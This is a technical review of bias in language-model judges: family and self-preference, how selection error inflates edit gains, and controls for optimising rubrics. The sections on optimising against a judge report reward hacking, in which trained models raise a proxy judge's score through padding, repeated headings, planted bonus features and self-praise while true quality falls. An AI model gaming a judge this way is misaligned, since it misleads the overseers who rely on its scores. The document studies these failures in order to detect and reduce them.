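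### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Developers' names are a crude guide to how alike two models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures likeness directly, from the answers two models give to multiple-choice questions. The measure, CAPA, is

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and c_exp is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% and they would share a wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so c_exp is 0.52. If they choose the same option 76 times, κₚ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. κₚ counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, which older measures of shared errors did not.

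Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because better models are also more like the judges. Adjusting for the graded model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

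As with GPT-5 and its own programs, this may not be favouritism, because the judge may share the graded model's mistakes. The researchers note that they have shown only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less like another without making it worse. The accuracy figures also come from the multiple-choice version, so adjusting for them controls only imperfectly for the quality of the free-form answers.

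Shared errors also matter when choosing a proposer, because a proposer that makes the same mistakes as the judge may misdiagnose them even with human labels. A developer could use CAPA to find one that is less likely to do this, by giving the candidates and the judge the same questions and preferring a capable proposer with a low κₚ with the judge, whichever company made it.

A second experiment in the same study gives this idea some indirect support. Small models labelled data for larger ones across 15 tasks, and the larger models improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. After the researchers adjusted for the gap in accuracy, similarity and improvement had a modest correlation of −0.35. The experiment tested training on labels, so it is only an analogy for written edits.

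### Studies with little or no family effect

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts involving risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were both judges and models under test. A chart of the failure rates each judge assigned showed no strong sign that judges were easier on their own families. But the failure rates ranged from about 2% to 58%, and differences that large can easily hide a moderate bias. The check also relied on comparing the failure rates a judge gave its own family with those it gave other families, the same comparison that made the Qwen judge look so biased and the Yi judge so fair.

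Their regression, which adjusts for how strict each judge is and how weak each model is, did find leniency toward related models. The coefficient for a shared family was −0.350, so the odds of a judge calling a related model's response unacceptable were about 30% lower. If unrelated judges would reject 30% of a model's responses, a related judge would reject about 23%. The regression doesn't account for several judges rating the same response, so the published p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ may be too small.

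Krishna-Kumar and colleagues effectively measured self-preference rather than preference for related models. The regression used 7,489 verdicts, just under the 7,500 that three judges would give on five models' responses to 500 prompts. The five models were the three judges themselves plus Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2, so the only member of each judge's family was the judge itself. The benchmark also tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and including them in the regression would have given two pairs of sibling models.

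*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) is a better example of a null result. Its judges scored two small models, Qwen3 8B and Granite 4.1 8B, as dental hygiene coaches. The judges included larger Qwen and Granite models, with a Gemma model as the unrelated control. The researchers compared the gap between the two coaches' scores from each related judge with the gap from Gemma, so that a difference in quality between the coaches could not be mistaken for bias. No judge met their criterion for family preference. The only clear difference was in the opposite direction, as the Qwen judge favoured the Granite coach on correctness more than Gemma did.

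Evidence that models favour related models is mixed for image captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models caption 4,500 images and score all the captions. They adjusted for each judge's general strictness and each writer's average quality. All twelve models favoured their own captions. Four of the models were built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, and these favoured one another in nine of the twelve possible pairings of judge and writer. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would be favourable about 7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had inherited parts of its training. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no known connection, also strongly favoured each other.

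Statistical power explains some of the disagreement between studies. Awuni and colleagues repeated their experiment with smaller judges at full numerical precision and about a third of the prompts. It is unclear from the paper whether the smaller models also wrote the answers; if they did, this run measured self-preference. The average difference was almost the same, at 6.6 points, but the interval for Qwen was −0.1 to 7.6 and Llama's started at zero. A study of either family alone might have reported no effect. The dental study, with only two coaches and two related judges, could have missed a preference of a few points in the same way.

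The size of the preference also varies by task. In the main experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the difference was 3.9 points on prompts from one benchmark, WildBench, and 7.7 on prompts from the other two. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and more on writing and programming. Even on questions with a right answer, though, judges still gave higher marks to models like themselves when they had to work out the answer on their own.

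There is less evidence that the rubric matters. When Awuni and colleagues replaced their rubric with a neutral prompt, the average fell from 6.7 points to 6.3. Their rubric was a general one for comparing two answers. Scoring narrow qualities such as correctness separately, as in the dental study, may leave less room for the judge's preferences.

The choice of models probably matters at least as much. Llama judges showed the smallest preference for their own family in the panel of four and the least leakage when people checked the verdicts. On medical answers, they graded their own more strictly than those of unrelated models. Finding no preference in a Llama judge is therefore weak evidence about a Gemini or Qwen judge.

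## Optimising a system against a judge's verdict

A judge's bias can do more damage when the judge's scores decide which changes to another system are kept. In Wahi's document-review loop, for example, an edit told the agent to use the judge's favoured vocabulary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that optimising a model against a learned scorer first raises the model's true quality and then lowers it, while the score keeps rising. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) and Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found similar exploitation in feedback loops that don't change the model's weights.

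Wahi works through a small example of how this happens. A system has five possible answers, and the judge scores three of them about right. It badly overrates the other two, which make up 4% of the system's ordinary output. The system draws several answers and returns the one the judge scores highest. With eight draws, average true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.68, because the judge usually picks a good answer over a bad one. With thousands of draws, average quality falls to about 0.10, because the rarest answer nearly always turns up, and the judge gives that almost worthless answer full marks. Checking the judge against human labels on ordinary answers would hardly have revealed the fault.

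### A judge decides which edits survive

Some agents, like the judges in Eval-Skill, work from a skill document that an optimiser can edit. SkillOpt, one such optimiser, keeps an edit only if it raises the agent's score on a set of test questions, which is calculated using an answer key. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge without the key could make that decision instead. The agent was Claude Haiku and the main judge was Claude Sonnet. The tasks were research mathematics with five options per question, factual questions with free-text answers, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions with four options.

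Their theory is that a judge without the key has to solve the question itself and approve the agent's answer if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge solves the question and k the number of possible answers. The judge approves a right answer with probability c. It approves a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if all mistakes are equally likely. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Under this theory,

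AUC = ½ · [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)].

A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions has an AUC of 0.73. One that solves 25% is guessing, so its AUC is 0.5.

The formula gives an upper limit, because a judge may share the agent's mistakes. If the judge in the example approved 40% of the wrong answers instead of 13%, its AUC would fall to 0.6. Chen and colleagues expect shared mistakes especially between models with similar training, so a judge from the agent's own family may be unreliable even if it doesn't prefer the family's style.

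To test the limit, they had judges score the agent's answers without letting the scores affect which edits survived.

| Task | Judge | Questions the judge solves | Upper limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Claude Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions | Claude Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions | Claude Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
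| GPQA-Diamond | Claude Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Claude Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

On the factual questions, Haiku solved more than Sonnet but graded worse. It was grading answers from a Haiku agent, so it may have repeated the agent's mistakes. Taken at face value, the theory implies that Haiku approved about 37% of the wrong answers and Sonnet about 10%, though noise in Haiku's scores could also explain the difference.

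Judges then decided which edits to keep. A false accept is an edit that the judge kept although it made the agent worse according to the key, and a false reject is one that the judge discarded although it made the agent better. A judge passed the screen if its AUC was clearly above 0.5.

| Task | Who decides | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
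| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 82.5% | 0% | 44% |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 84.2% | 33% | 33% |
| Factual questions | Random choice | 87.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 23.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random choice | 35.0% | 25% | 25% |

No judge produced a better agent than random choice did. On mathematics the judge did harm, and both of its runs ended below both random runs. On the factual questions, the judge that passed the screen avoided harmful edits but rejected so many good ones that its agent finished slightly behind the agent whose judge had failed the screen. The rates probably come from a handful of edits each, since there were three runs per row on the factual questions and two on mathematics. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the screen predicts the kind of error a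 judge makes, not the final score.

### Is grading limited by solving?

In the proposed screen, the judge first answers sample questions without the key, and a developer rejects it if it does no better than guessing. The developer then compares the judge's scores for right and wrong answers to the same question. This comparison matters because a judge can look competent just by giving low marks on hard questions, which agents get wrong more often. On the factual questions, Sonnet's AUC was 0.855 across all answers but 0.735 between answers to the same question.

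Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for the first part. Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA-Diamond counting only the questions it finished, and 62.6% counting unfinished ones as wrong. On a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training, it scored 54.7%.

A judge can pass the first part and still grade no better than chance. Two small judges, from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, solved 37% and 42% of the GPQA questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.47, where chance is 0.5. Failing the first part is more informative, provided that a judge really can't grade questions it can't solve.

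But a judge can sometimes grade answers to problems it can't solve. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, while checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A judge that never found the factors would have a c of 0, and the formula would put its accuracy at 50%, yet it could grade every answer correctly. A judge could also spot a visibly false step in a long proof, or a comma in a text that must not contain any, without being able to write a correct version itself. The screen would reject useful judges on such tasks.

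Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to questions with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. They also distinguish solving a question unaided from solving it after reading someone else's attempt, which can be easier. They give this as one of two explanations for why Haiku beat the supposed limit by 0.10 on GPQA. The other is the effect of difficulty, which they could not remove there because the agent had answered each question only once. But if c means the ability to solve a question with the answer in view, the claim is close to a tautology, that a judge grades as well as it can grade. The claim is informative only when unaided solving is a good stand-in for that ability, and this assumption fails on tasks where answers are easy to check.

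Within those limits, the evidence is fairly good. The published figures for four more judges on the three tasks give twelve cases, and the measured AUC exceeds the formula's limit in four of them. Two of the four are on the factual questions, where the effect of difficulty is large enough to explain them. In the other two, the AUC is close to 0.5 and the excess may be noise.

A larger drawback is that both parts of the screen need an answer key. A developer with a key for the whole task can score answers against it and doesn't need a judge. Open-ended tasks such as writing do need a judge, but they have no single right answer, and Chen and colleagues leave them to future work.

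For open-ended tasks, developers usually give the judge a rubric, which supplies part of the answer. The judge can then check whether an answer states that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy without already knowing that it does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small GPT-OSS-20B agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 90% of such criteria, compared with 93% for GPT-5. But GPT-4o-mini agreed on only 83% for medical answers and 76% for scientific ones. Even with a rubric, a judge has to check carefully, and a model in training can learn to exploit one that doesn't.

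### Two judges score the same answers

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this during training in *Rubric Dropout*. A Qwen3 model wrote 16 answers to each medical or scientific question, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer against a rubric for that question. The training method, GRPO, makes answers that score above their group's average more likely. Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues gave the model new questions from other benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, the proxy judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they call the gold judge, scored the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token, too much to score every answer during training. Neither judge belongs to the Qwen family, so family preference is unlikely to explain a difference between their scores.

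The proxy-gold gap is the proxy judge's score minus the gold judge's score. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the proxy judge marks as met and the gold judge rejects. When all criteria have equal weight, the gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the gold judge marks as met. After 600 steps of medical training, the proxy judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 87.7% of the criteria and the gold judge, Sonnet, passed 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. Overclaims made up 41.5% of the criteria, and Sonnet alone passed 2.5%. GPT-4o-mini passed about four in five of the criteria that Sonnet rejected.

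One judge may be more lenient than the other, so a large gap alone does not show exploitation. Detecting it requires looking at how the two scores change, as in these invented series.

| | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy judge, both series | 50 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Gold judge, first series | 30 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| Gap, first series | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gold judge, second series | 30 | 40 | 37 | 33 |
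| Gap, second series | 20 | 20 | 29 | 37 |

In the first series, the proxy judge's scores are always 20 points too high, but every gain also appears in the gold judge's scores. Wahi points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. GRPO also subtracts the group's average, so the extra 20 points don't affect training. In the second series, the judges agree up to step 200. After that, the model makes changes that raise the proxy judge's scores but lower the gold judge's.

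The gap between the proxy score and the true score can also change without exploitation. Suppose the proxy judge passes every criterion that an answer meets and a fixed share f of the criteria it fails. If the answer meets a share q of the criteria, its proxy score is q + f(1 − q), and the gap is f(1 − q). The gap shrinks as answers improve, but the proxy score still rises and falls with q. If the proxy score rises while q falls, f must have grown, so the answers now contain more of whatever misleads the judge.

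The real curves looked like the second series. In medical training of the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In scientific training, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

### The gold judge may change its standards too

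This argument assumes that the gold judge's bias stays the same as the answers change. Yang and colleagues concede that it might not. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. If Sonnet dislikes that style more than a doctor would, its scores could fall without any loss of medical quality. The numbers in the second series above would be the same if the true quality had followed the first series and the gold judge had become 9 points too harsh by step 300 and 17 by step 400.

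Some of the evidence makes it unlikely that Sonnet was reacting only to style. Late in the scientific training, every answer hit the length limit, which is a fault by any standard. The runs that Yang and colleagues protected against exploitation kept higher scores mainly on criteria about content, such as comparisons and limitations. If Sonnet had been reacting only to style, the medical criteria about communication should have differed most, but they differed less than those about clinical content.

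Mahmoud and colleagues reduce the dependence on one judge by counting a criterion as wrongly credited only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all reject it. These judges agreed reasonably well with medical and scientific experts, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. But the experts had marked answers by GPT-4 models, not by a model trained for hundreds of steps against a judge's verdicts. The three judges could still share a bias against the style that such training produces.

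Another approach is to plant a known bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 4B on scores from a Qwen3.5 27B judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature. They separately tracked the score without the bonus. The table gives the step at which the model began to exploit the bonus and the model's later score on a related benchmark.

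| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction following: first exploited | Score | Medical: first exploited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| A fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 | Never | – |
| Praise of its own answer | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 and 42.8. Whenever it learned to exploit a bonus, it scored lower than it would have after clean training, and on instruction following it ended up below its starting score. On the medical questions, the models that learned to use the favoured words or blessings still improved a little, so a rising benchmark score does not rule out exploitation.

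The model generally found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it early in training, because rewarding those answers also made the feature more common. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features the model never exploited were too rare in their domains for the model to encounter. A short training run may therefore fail to reveal a bias that the model would exploit in a longer one. The clean score still comes from a language model with its own biases, but the researchers at least know which fault they introduced.

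### Dropping criteria at random

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tested removing a random part of the rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, at each training step. They used the same shortened rubric for all 16 answers to a question so that the scores were comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is missing.

Suppose one answer beats the group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. In general, the variance of the lead is

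f(1 − f) · Σ dₖ²,

where f is the chance of dropping a criterion and dₖ is the lead on criterion k. That gives 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The model should therefore learn narrow tricks less steadily than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

The next table gives the gold judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, with and without dropping half the criteria, and the unprotected run's best score at any point.

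| Training | Full rubric | Half dropped | Best score with full rubric | Overclaim fraction, full → half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2% | 30.1% | 31.2% | 40.4% → 37.2% |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2% | 26.2% | 27.9% | 47.1% → 41.2% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 57.6% → 55.3% |
| Science, 8B | 50.4% | 57.4% | 67.5% | 37.3% → 29.5% |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% | 43.7% | 63.2% | 46.7% → 43.4% |
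| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% | 37.8% | 50.3% | 48.3% → 44.1% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science model lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. In every row, stopping the full-rubric run at its best point would have given a higher score than letting the half-rubric run continue. Finding that point requires regular checks by a gold judge, whereas dropping criteria requires nothing extra, so a developer could reasonably do both.

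The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from one run. Yang and colleagues repeated only the 4B medical run, and the second attempt scored 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% with the full rubric. The science gains for the 8B model are more convincing, since dropping 30% also raised its score by 6.4 points.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together improved the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain comes from the repeated 4B medical runs, and in the first pair of runs, dropping them together lowered the score by 1.1 points.

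### Which criteria models exploit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more careful GPT-OSS-120B as judge, then compared versions of the model 25 training steps apart on individual criteria. Their exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel judges say were not met. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medical training and from 63% to 75% in scientific training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini just as much.

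These rates are probably too low. A criterion counts only if all three panel judges reject it, and one of them, GPT-5.4, comes from the same developer as both training judges. If GPT-5.4 shares some of their mistakes, those cases aren't counted.

The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated, or a claim without the reason the criterion asked for. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of a general weakness in checking rubrics. However, another model sorted the errors using one-sentence descriptions that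 omitted their content, which may have made them look more alike than they were.

A better judge therefore prevented much of the exploitation, but the rubric was also flawed. About 90% of its weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted material, so the model could raise its score by adding material without misleading the judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of safety disclaimers that answers included rose from 26% to 60%, while compliance with criteria about what to leave out fell from 59% to 53%.

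The three panel judges then compared this model's answers with those from before training, once with the rubric and once without. On the 432 questions where both comparisons had a winner, they preferred the trained model on 86% with the rubric, but the untrained model on 82% without it. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Its overall rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9 out of 7.

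The instructions for the second comparison acted as a rubric that favoured the untrained model. Judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These priorities are sensible, but they make the comparison less neutral than it sounds. No human judges made the same comparison. On HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria and 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.2 points. The difference between the two results suggests that the balance of a rubric matters, although the questions also differed.

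A proposer could act on both findings. It could split a criterion with several parts into separate ones, so that a judge can't pass the whole criterion when only one part is met, and it could add criteria that penalise false or irrelevant material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing such penalties but have not yet done so.

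## Tests that separate a better judge from an exploited one

Suppose a proposer splits the criteria in this way and the judge's agreement with people rises by five points. The judge may have improved, but the gain may also be due to luck, or the edit may have taught the judge which score is common or made it more lenient toward one company's models. A developer can test for each of these explanations.

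| Control | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| A human-labelled test set, used once | The edit won by luck or fits only the items that selected it |
| A constant-answer baseline | The judge only learned the commonest score |
| A sham edit of equal length | Any rewrite of that length would have helped |
| The same edit given to judges from other families | The edit only suits the quirks of one judge |
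| Favour toward each family, before and after the edit | Agreement rose because the judge leans toward a family that often wins |
| Other kinds of task | The edit fits one benchmark |
| A judge frozen before anything is optimised against it | The optimised system's score rose because the judge's standards changed |

Mechanical checks and unpassable cases catch some broken edits, but they don't explain why a working edit scored well.

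### The best of twenty equal edits

A proposer writes 20 edits, and the judge's true accuracy is 70% under each of them. The developer scores each edit on a separate sample of 50 answers, so each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 points. The highest of 20 such measurements is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the winning edit's measured accuracy is about 82%, which is 12 points too high.

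Most loops score all the edits on the same answers. If those answers happen to be easy, every score rises together, and this part of the luck doesn't help any edit to win. The expected excess is then about

1.87 · √(d / 2n),

where n is the number of answers and d is the share on which the judge is right under one edit but wrong under another. With 50 shared answers and a d of 20%, the winner looks about 8 points too good. If the edits differ so little that d is 5%, the excess is about 4 points. (Separate samples correspond to a d of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, which gives the 12 points again.) Shared answers therefore reduce selection error without removing it. The developer should also run the unedited judge on the same answers, since an easy set would flatter all the edited ones.

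The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so 16 times as many answers should cut it to a quarter. Hu and Tang's measurements with 16 and 256 items roughly fit this.

A held-out test set is a fair test only the first time it is used. If a developer sees a disappointing test score, changes the proposer's instructions and runs the loop again, the test set has become part of the acceptance rule, even though the proposer never saw it. Zeng and colleagues tested only the last rubric, which avoided choosing among rounds, but they then used the same test results to pick the trained judges. Li and colleagues seem to have picked their best iteration by its validation score. Their 20 validation sections came from only five papers, so they probably carry less information than 20 unrelated texts.

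The simplest remedy is to choose the edit using one set of answers, then score only that edit against fresh human labels. If the developer wants to test 20 edits on the fresh set, a rough correction is to require each gain to be about three standard errors above zero instead of two.

### Constant answers and missing ones

In their main benchmark, on self-modelling, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a constant baseline, which is a predictor that ignores the question, usually by always giving the most common answer or the average. This reduced Qwen3 8B's score from 0.702 to 0.108. They did not apply the same correction to the edited rubrics, where it would have been just as useful.

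Rank correlation offers some protection even without a baseline, because adding a point to every score doesn't change the ranking. *SPLICE* raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.555 to about 0.65 across six judges, which a uniform shift in scores cannot explain. Selection error may account for part of the gain, because the figure comes from validation data. Searching step by step mattered, since drawing several rubrics at once and keeping the best one gave a lower correlation than the original rubric.

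Missing verdicts can also distort a comparison. Spangher and colleagues ran their instruction-optimising loop for judges from four families. The largest gain was about 0.05, on predicting which papers reviewers would accept. On that task, their main judge, Gemma 4 31B, marked 27% of its answers as not applicable with the original instructions and 8% with the optimised ones. Qwen2.5 32B and Microsoft's phi-4 showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.045 and 0.038, while a Mistral judge lost about 0.01 on every task. Some of the gain may therefore come from judges answering more often rather than judging better. Comparing only the items that a judge scored under both sets of instructions would separate the two effects.

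### Sham edits

To make a sham edit, the proposer rewrites the rubric to the same length as the real edit without receiving any evidence of the judge's errors. In a stricter version, the proposer receives the usual evidence with the human labels shuffled among the answers, so the prompt looks the same but the labels are useless. If the sham edit raises agreement as much as the real one, the gain did not depend on evidence of the judge's errors.

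Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, ran a similar control on the skill documents that agents work from, rather than on rubrics. Six models each revised expert-written documents 30 times. The models were told to find problems and improve the text, but they received no tasks, results or other feedback. Agents built on the same models then used the revised documents. On a benchmark of 87 multi-step tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one revision and by 14.6 after 30. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no document.

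A sham edit can therefore change the judge's results, so a developer needs to compare the real edit with both the sham and the original. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of answers under the original rubric, 66% after a sham edit and 73% after a real one. The real edit raised agreement by 3 points overall. The evidence about errors added 7 points, but careless rewording took away 4. The proposer might do better if it had to leave most of the rubric unchanged.

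To see what the rewrites lost, Guo and colleagues also had each model write ten documents on the same topic without seeing the expert's, then checked which items from the expert's document appeared in them. After thirty rewrites, 84% of the items found in all ten documents had survived, but only 23% of those found in none. Restoring the lost items found in none of the ten recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost on the multi-step tasks, twice as much as restoring the other lost items.

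If the same thing happens to rubrics, repeated editing would first remove the criteria that the proposer would not have written. The rubric would drift toward the proposer's own idea of a good answer, which may suit models from its family, even if the proposer never saw their answers. Nobody seems to have tested this on rubrics. A developer can easily check for it by seeing which of the original criteria remain in the final version.

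Emphasis can matter too. Without changing the expert's text, Guo and colleagues marked the points that a model would not have written itself and asked the agent in an added note to follow them closely. The pass rate rose by 4.8 points. When a proposer moves a criterion to the top of a rubric or puts it in capitals, any gain may come from the emphasis rather than new wording.

### The same edit on other judges and other tasks

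Giving one judge's edited rubric to judges from other model families shows whether the gain depends on the original judge. A rule that states something true about the task should help most competent judges, but one that compensates for a single judge's habit, such as giving too many 4s, may help that judge and harm a stricter one. Yue and colleagues exchanged skills among Qwen and DeepSeek judges, and the skills passed this test on their main benchmark.

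A gain can also fail to transfer because the new judge is too weak. Li and colleagues tried their tuned rubrics with four judges on stories and Wikipedia articles. Three of the judges scored the human text above Muse's, but Qwen3.5 27B scored Muse's text higher by 0.55 and 0.39 points. Li and colleagues conclude that a weak judge can't detect the difference. The test therefore needs at least one judge from another family that is as capable as the original. Researchers should also report each judge's results separately, because a committee's majority vote can hide the fact that the edit made one member worse.

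Giving the same rubric to a different judge can also help reveal self-preference. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Muse each use two kinds of rubric to score Muse's sections against the human ones. The table gives the average scoring lead of the human sections on the validation papers.

| Judge | Rubric written without the human section | Rubric written with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 1.79 | 2.49 |
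| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1.35 | 2.51 |

With the ordinary rubrics, Muse scored its own writing 0.44 points higher, relative to the human text, than GPT-5.6 did. This could be self-preference, or Muse may use a narrower part of the scale. When the model that wrote the rubric had seen the human section, the difference disappeared on the validation papers but was still 0.58 points on the training papers. The validation set is probably too small to settle the matter.

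Changing the task can reveal shortcuts that changing the judge might miss, because a new judge on the same benchmark can take the same shortcut as the old one. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, a skill for the wrong domain made a judge perform worse than it did with no skill. Ding, Pang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) that rubric edits that pass a benchmark can also shift a judge's verdicts outside that benchmark.

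### Why accuracy and family favour can rise together

Accuracy counts all errors equally, so it doesn't show whom they favour. An edit can remove many errors that hurt a judge's own model family and add a few that help it. In an invented example, a judge from family A compares 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one from family A and one from family B. People prefer A's answer in half of the pairs.

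| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when A's answer is better (500 pairs) | 350 | 450 |
| Correct when B's answer is better (500 pairs) | 350 | 330 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% |
| Pairs wrongly awarded to A | 150 | 170 |
| Pairs wrongly awarded to B | 150 | 50 |
| Net favour toward A | 0 points | 12 points |

An ordinary acceptance rule would keep this edit because it gains 8 points. The edit might tell the judge to reward explicit caveats. Careful answers often have them, so the edit is useful overall. But if A's models add caveats even to wrong answers, the edit also raises the scores of those answers.

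A lopsided set of answers makes this more likely. If A's answer were better in 700 of the 1,000 pairs, a judge that always chose A would be right 70% of the time, so an edit that moved the judge toward A could raise accuracy without making it better at judging quality. If the test set had equal numbers of wins for each family, favoring A regardless of quality would not raise accuracy. The developer should then report wrong awards to each family separately, before and after the edit, on the same answers.

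Without a quality label for every pair, the developer can compare the edited judge with unrelated judges. Awuni and colleagues write the average credit that judge j gives to family c as

P(j, c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γⱼ_c.

Here μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the judge's general generosity, b_c is the strength of the family's answers, and γⱼ_c is any extra credit this judge gives this family. Comparing judges on the same answers is fairer because it removes the effect of answer strength. In the panel of four judges, that comparison gives 4/3 · γ for a judge's own family. Comparing one judge's credit across families gives 4/3 · (b + γ), which had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

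To measure the effect of an edit, a developer would compare the judges in this way before and after it, leaving the other judges unedited. A rise would mean that the edited judge now scores its own family higher relative to the panel. It would not prove that the higher scores were undeserved, because a judge that gets better at recognising good answers will also give more credit to a strong family. The developer would still need a sample of human labels to tell these cases apart.

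### Two proposers and two judges

Measuring favour doesn't show whether a related proposer writes better or worse edits. Testing that requires at least one proposer and one judge from each of two model families, A and B, in all four proposer-judge pairings. The table gives made-up gains in agreement with human labels.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer A | 6 points | 4 points |
| Proposer B | 5 points | 5 points |

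Looking only at proposer A, one might conclude that sharing a family adds 2 points. But judge A might simply have more room for improvement than judge B. Proposer B provides the comparison, and it gains 5 points with either judge. The family effect is the difference between the two differences:

(6 − 4) − (5 − 5) = 2 points.

If proposer A were better at editing overall, both of its gains would rise and the family effect would not change. The same would be true if judge A were easier to improve. The related pairs gain 5.5 points on average and the unrelated pairs 4.5, so a related proposer adds 1 point per judge. The family effect is 2 points because it sums this advantage over both judges.

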